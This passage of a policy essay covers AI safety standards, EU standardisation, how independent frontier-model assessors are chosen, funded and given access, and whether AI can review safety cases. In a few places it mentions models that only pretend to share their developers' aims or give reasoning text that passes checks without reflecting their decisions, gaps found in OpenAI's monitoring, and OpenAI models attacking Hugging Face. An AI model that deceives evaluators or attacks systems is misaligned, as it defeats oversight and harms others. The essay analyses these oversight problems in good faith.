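| The vision network finds 99.9% of people in a set of test images | When the robot no longer uses images, or the images no longer resemble the factory | Run the test |
| The network's confidence score exceeds 0.95 before the robot moves | When a new model has no such score | Read the score |

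The second requirement is both durable and easy to check, so standards do not always have to trade one for the other. It has both qualities because it describes the robot's movement, which anyone can measure without knowing what controls the robot. Committees writing standards for physical equipment should look for requirements of this kind first.

Standards committees will find few requirements that are both technology-neutral and measurable for a general-purpose model that answers questions online. "The model does not help anyone attack a hospital" is technology-neutral, but nobody can measure it directly. A committee could require a test with a fixed set of 500 dangerous questions, which any assessor could use. But developers would soon train their models to refuse those 500, and attackers would ask something else. An assessor must therefore either use judgement to apply a vague requirement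 or apply a precise one that may already be out of date.

### The case for starting early

In a 2019 report on standards for AI governance, Peter Cihon urged AI safety researchers to work with standards bodies. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung renewed the call in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their post concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly, and they expect lawmakers to base regulation on existing technical standards. In the United States, for example, a law can refer to a standard that a private body has already written.

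O'Keefe and colleagues argue that when lawmakers want to act, they may pass over a good safety method if no standard describes it, or adopt a weaker one that a committee has already written up. Since building or reforming a standards body takes several years, O'Keefe and colleagues recommend starting before the methods are complete. They add that committees can update standards faster than legislatures can update laws, and that a written standard lowers the cost for new companies to adopt good practice.

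The European delay partly supports this argument. Legislators passed the AI Act before the standards it relies on existed, and two years later they had to change its dates. If CEN and CENELEC had been further along in 2024, the original dates might have held. But the delay does not show that early standards would have been good. If the committee had fixed its test methods in 2021, when it began, general-purpose models might have made some of them obsolete before the Act took effect.

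In a comment on the post, Cihon pointed out that standards rarely influence the companies at the front of a field and mostly spread good practice from those companies to everyone else. For the humanoid robot, a standard could help a small manufacturer adopt a protective stop that larger ones already use. It is less likely to help the first company with a new kind of model work out how to make it safe.

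### The case against

Early standards can lock an industry into methods that later prove poor. Suppose a committee requires developers to check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Laboratories train staff and buy software for the test, and customers begin to demand the certificate. Two years later, a developer designs a model that does not reason in words. The developer could abandon the design, or make the model produce text that passes the test but does not reflect how the model reaches decisions. The second outcome is worse than having no standard, because the certificate would give false confidence.

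Lock-in can be useful, though. If people can supervise models only while the models' reasoning stays readable, a standard that discourages unreadable designs helps preserve that supervision. The committee would need to state this purpose so that developers do not treat the test as a formality.

A harmonised standard can keep its legal effect after it stops being useful. Authorities go on presuming that products meeting it comply with the law until someone intervenes. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission then follows a formal procedure to decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. But someone first has to realise that the standard no longer works.

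A further objection is that industry influences the standards. O'Keefe and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of private standards, along with slowness, weaker democratic accountability and a tendency to favour uniformity over experiment. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It had asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts in JTC 21. In August 2025, the Commission's services replied that they held no documents showing these affiliations and did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes directly.

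The Commission defended its supervision. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not comply with the law, but it has no power to interfere in the technical content of one that does.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission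 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her findings weaken the claim that nobody in public office checks the result. The concern about dominance remains, because the Commission reviews what a committee has written and may not see what it left out. If JTC 21 published its experts' affiliations, outsiders could look for requirements that suit one company's technology. Influence is also more dangerous in an early standard, because few people outside the leading companies yet know the technology well enough to object.

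These objections apply most strongly to detailed tests. Committees can agree early on definitions, record keeping and procedures for managing change, with much less risk of lock-in.

### Faster routes and replaceable parts

On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed speeding up European standardisation in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the average standard would take four years instead of six. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, accept interim documents as support for compliance, and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) adds that the deadlines would be binding and that a digital platform would track progress. Parliament and the Council have not yet approved the proposal.

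The four-year target would do little to speed up AI standards. EN 18286 took three years and five months from request to citation, and standards delivered in April 2027 would have taken just under four years. The AI standards have missed their deadlines but are faster than the European average. A binding deadline would not have changed the amount of technical work in 2025, although it might have made CEN and CENELEC assign more people to it. Interim documents are more promising, because a robot maker could use a sound draft on logging while experts were still arguing about cybersecurity.

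Small drafting groups can also save time, but they conflict with the Ombudsman's request for openness. A few experts who already know the subject can finish a text quickly, but they are more likely to come from companies that can afford to send staff to every meeting. Publishing the group's drafts and the reasons for its choices would reduce this problem without adding much time.

The Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which KAN's *Omnibus packages* describes as an alternative when the standards bodies deliver nothing or deliver something inadequate. The Commission would still need the technical knowledge that a committee normally supplies. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warns that copyright may force the Commission either to leave out international standards, which weakens global alignment, or to reproduce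 them without compensation and risk legal disputes. CADE says the Commission is drafting guidelines as a fallback. These avoid the copyright dispute if the Commission writes them in its own words, but they are a weaker substitute because they bring no presumption of compliance.

Review dates help only if revision is quick. If a committee reviews a standard every five years and takes four years to revise it, users may be following nine-year-old requirements. The committee could instead set each requirement to expire unless renewed. But if the replacement is late, manufacturers lose a document they rely on and will press for an extension, much as happened with the high-risk duties.

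Standards would be better if they recorded the assumptions behind each test and required a review of the test when an assumption fails. For example, a requirement to check a model's written reasoning would list the assumption that the reasoning reflects how the model decides. A developer or assessor who found evidence against this assumption could ask for a review the same week.

The most promising structure is a durable general standard with technical annexes that committees can replace separately. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 partly follows this structure by referring to TS 22440 for some AI. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly recommend several layers of standards. At least one layer would require an organisation to look for safety problems in good faith, so that it could not assume a system was safe because a checklist was complete.

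The AI Act has roughly this structure already, with a general law and separate standards for the detail, and it shows the main weakness. The law was ready in 2024 and most of the detail still is not. A layered standard therefore needs a default rule for technologies that no annex covers. For robots like the one in the factory, it could look like this:

| Part | Content | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
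| General standard | Identify the hazards, limit speed and force, and reassess the robot after a change of design | Robots create new kinds of hazard, or society tolerates less risk |
| Annex on camera networks | Which test images to use, and how to measure missed people | Developers adopt new designs, or testers find a flaw in the method |
| Default where no annex applies | The AI may not perform a safety function, and the maker needs an independently reviewed safety case for its other tasks | A committee publishes an annex for the technology |

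Under the default, the developer of a new technology has a reason to help write an annex, since its product faces tighter limits until one exists. The committee also does not have to predict the robot's next model. If the supplier finishes the model before an annex exists, the factory can still use the robot with a separate protective stop.

A default is harder to write for a general-purpose model that people use online, because a separate stop mechanism can't control what they do with its answers. The standard could limit such a model to vetted users until the committee writes an annex for it. That would delay a commercial product, so a public authority would have to impose the limit and decide when the evidence was good enough to lift it.

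## Who is competent and independent enough to judge?

A public authority that restricts a new model to vetted users needs someone to examine the evidence before it lifts the restriction. That person has to understand the model, see how its developer built and tested it, and have nothing to gain from the result.

People who meet one of these requirements often fail another. Suppose the factory robot's maker wants an outside review of the replacement model, which has a new design:

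| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer on the supplier's design team | Knows the design best | Complete | None: reviews their own work |
| A former member of that team | Knows the design as it was on leaving | Needs the supplier's permission | Doubtful, if they still own shares |
| An engineer at a rival supplier | Knows similar designs | The supplier will probably refuse | Has a reason to find fault |
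| A university researcher | May know published designs like it | Needs the supplier's permission | Good, unless the supplier funds the laboratory |
| A machinery assessor at a TÜV company | Knows robots, but not this kind of model | Depends on the contract | Paid by the robot's maker |

The conflict between competence and independence eases as a design ages, because engineers change jobs and researchers publish, but by then the robot may have been in use for years. A maker who keeps safety functions separate from the model has many more assessors to choose from, because a machinery assessor can judge a stop function of this kind without understanding the model.

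Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets much the same requirements for people who examine frontier models. They need to know how tests go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and they should not own shares in the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the freedom to publish as a further condition.

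### Independence that rises with the risk

Functional-safety engineers require more independence when more depends on the safety function. The first edition of IEC 61508-1 already had a table of minimum levels, as IEC's list of contents shows. The 2010 edition sets them by SIL:

| SIL | Least independent assessor allowed | If the design is novel or complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another person | Another person |
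| 2 | Another person | Another department |
| 3 | Another department | Another organisation |
| 4 | Another organisation | Another organisation |

If a trained network decided when the factory robot stops, its novelty would be a reason to choose an assessor from another department at SIL 2, or from another organisation at SIL 3. The rule is sensible, but it calls for more independence when the technology is new, which is also when few people outside the design team understand it.

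Standards therefore have to require competence as well as independence. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the first edition required companies to identify the people carrying out the assessment and ensure that they were competent, and the 2010 edition extended this to everyone who carries out a defined safety activity. IEC lists more detailed competence requirements and a new annex on levels of independence for assurance activities among the changes in the third edition. The annex covers verification, validation, assessment and audit, according to a summary of IEC's 2025 draft.

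Wider independence requirements would be useful for AI because a final assessor cannot repeat all the earlier work. If the engineer who trained the robot's network also picks the test images, they may unintentionally choose scenes that the network handles well, and an assessor who sees only the final score would not notice.

When the only experts in a technology work for its developer, a standard cannot create independent ones. One workable compromise is for an independent assessor to lead the assessment, question the developer's specialists, and check their answers with tests the developer did not choose.

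### Accreditation and liability

A factory owner who cannot judge an assessor's competence can check whether the assessor is accredited. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. But an accreditor checks a certifier's work against an agreed method, and none exists for class III technology.

Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful even when the client pays them, but only if the law or contract says what they should have checked. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a patient sued the company that had certified the quality system of a French breast implant maker, which had used industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland had announced its visits in advance and had not examined the implants or the maker's business records. The EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced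 visits or carry out those examinations, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. Whether the company owed damages was a matter for national law. A standard for AI assessors should therefore list the minimum checks. Otherwise, an assessor could reduce its risk of being sued by checking less.

Liability also works badly for very large harms. Suppose an assessor charges £200,000 to review a model and believes there is a one-in-1,000 chance of having missed a fault that causes £1 billion of damage. The expected liability is £1 million, so a prudent firm would refuse the work or charge at least five times as much. A cap on damages would make firms willing to take the work, but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

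### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market employ about 12,500 people, but finds the quality of their services unclear. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance comes from a UKAS-accredited body. The companies struggle to hire people who know machine learning as well as law, governance and standards, and mostly train auditors themselves. Their clients often withhold information, either to protect trade secrets or because nobody has told them what an assessor needs.

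The government considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual assessors, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals. Certifying a process such as a bias audit would take time and money, might imply agreement on methods where none exists, and would make the process harder to update. Accrediting firms requires standards, which are still few and narrow.

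A consortium will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information each type of assessment requires. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the work on professional standards, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. A separate £11 million fund will pay for new assurance methods.

Certifying people first suits systems of unknown form, because a good auditor can adapt to a design that a certified process does not cover. But a certificate does not show that its holder can adapt. Someone who qualifies in 2027 may know nothing about the model the robot uses in 2028, so auditors would need to renew the qualification regularly and be required to decline work they do not understand.

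Who funds assessors' training also affects their independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The British fund is for research, so the sums are not strictly comparable. But private spending on this scale could mean that many future assessors are trained by the companies they are supposed to judge.

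### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, in negotiations as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

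Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce published its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

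| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their raw written reasoning, and selected internal evaluations |
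| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce will report the refusals |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories | Redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

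Anthropic's terms are more open, but the ban on sharing architectural details matters a great deal for a new kind of system, because an assessor who does not know that the architecture has changed cannot ask whether the old tests still suit it. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks because assessors may also work for other companies, and it generally tries to share architectural details after internal approval when enough is at stake. METR also keeps the embedded team's work from its other researchers, which protects the secrets but prevents the team from freely consulting colleagues.

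Transluce may examine models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish findings only about released ones. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it.

Of OpenAI's other two assessors, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work is closer to consultancy than to independent judgement, though it may well make the models safer.

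Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to interview staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. An employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about that conversation.

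OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. But Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions. A standards committee could adopt such rules now as a starting point, since none of them depends on how a model works.

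Even limited access can be useful. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a summer pilot. The testers gave the company a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose redactions. Transluce and Apollo can at least explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

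### What redactions and funding do to independence

Readers of a redacted report have to trust the assessor's judgement in place of the evidence they can't see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them, arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was assessing.

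His reason is serious, but outsiders cannot tell from a redacted page whether it applies. A second assessor, chosen by a public authority, could read the full version and report whether the evidence supports the conclusions, and the secrets would reach only a few more people.

METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and the original version of the review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from July's models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These disagreements are better evidence of independence than any policy, although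 outsiders can't know what a reviewer decided to leave out.

Funding is the more familiar threat to independence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR relies on donations, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free.

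An assessor that refuses fees therefore still depends on developers. If it specialises in frontier models, it has only a few companies to study, and any of them can decline to invite it back. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them. Having developers pay into a common fund and a public authority assign the assessors would remove both the direct fee and the threat of exclusion.

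### Grading the audit

An "independently audited" label means little without a scale, because the audit could have lasted a week or a year. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. These range from a time-limited examination of a system at the first level to continuous verification of the developer's claims at the fourth, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

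Anthropic's own scheme has three tiers, which differ in how much access assessors get and how freely they can publish, not in how much confidence an audit justifies. First-tier assessors, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval. METR is the only assessor in the third tier. Giving new assessors less access at first is reasonable, but Anthropic decides who moves up, which gives first-tier assessors an obvious incentive to soften their criticism.

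IEC 61508 is a better basis for choosing the level, because its requirements rise with the risk and the novelty of the design. A short audit could be enough for the factory robot's model if a separate system provides the stop. A model that might help someone kill thousands has no such protection, so it needs the deepest audit available. A novel design would strengthen the case for having a public authority choose the auditor.

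### Can AI relieve the shortage of assessors?

Six outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its models attacked Hugging Face. They had only six days on site and could not read everything that thousands of AI agents had written. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

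Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) measured a related kind of judgement in *TASTE*. They had AI models choose one safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs and compared the choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

The best model's score of 60% on 92 pairs was barely distinguishable from chance, since guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% in about 95% of attempts. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored slightly below it. The lower score could be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that this kind of judgement is improving along with other abilities.

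Asking several models to vote would help only to a limited extent. If each model were right 60% of the time and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote of 13 models would be right 77% of the time. Models trained on similar data probably share many errors, as redundant networks in a protective system do, and in that case no number of votes would be enough.

Despite these results, AI can still help review a safety case. Choosing the more promising of two research proposals means predicting what will work, and even the human figure of 77% implies disagreement on about 21 of the 92 pairs. Much of a safety case review is more definite. An AI reviewer can check that every claim has evidence attached, that a test report describes the version now on sale, and that the failure rate follows from the hours of testing. People can verify each of these findings quickly.

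TASTE is more relevant to the last step, in which a reviewer decides whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the case has missed an important hazard. TASTE did not test these judgments directly, but they are harder than predicting which of two proposals experts would prefer, so there is little reason to trust a model with them if it cannot make that prediction.

An AI reviewer could still suggest hazards for a person to consider, as long as it doesn't suggest too many. Suppose a safety case has ten serious flaws and a human reviewer finds seven. An AI reviewer then finds one of the remaining three, but also raises 60 false alarms that each take two hours to dismiss. Dismissing them all takes 120 hours, or about three weeks of an assessor's time. That is worthwhile if the extra flaw could kill someone, but it takes up more of the time of assessors, who were already scarce.

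The AI reviewer also has to be independent. If it comes from the same supplier as the robot's model, it may share that model's weaknesses, and the supplier could have trained it to be lenient. A rival's model would be a better choice, but the supplier would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential safety case. Running the rival's model on the assessor's computers would prevent the rival from seeing the safety case, if the rival agreed to hand over the model.
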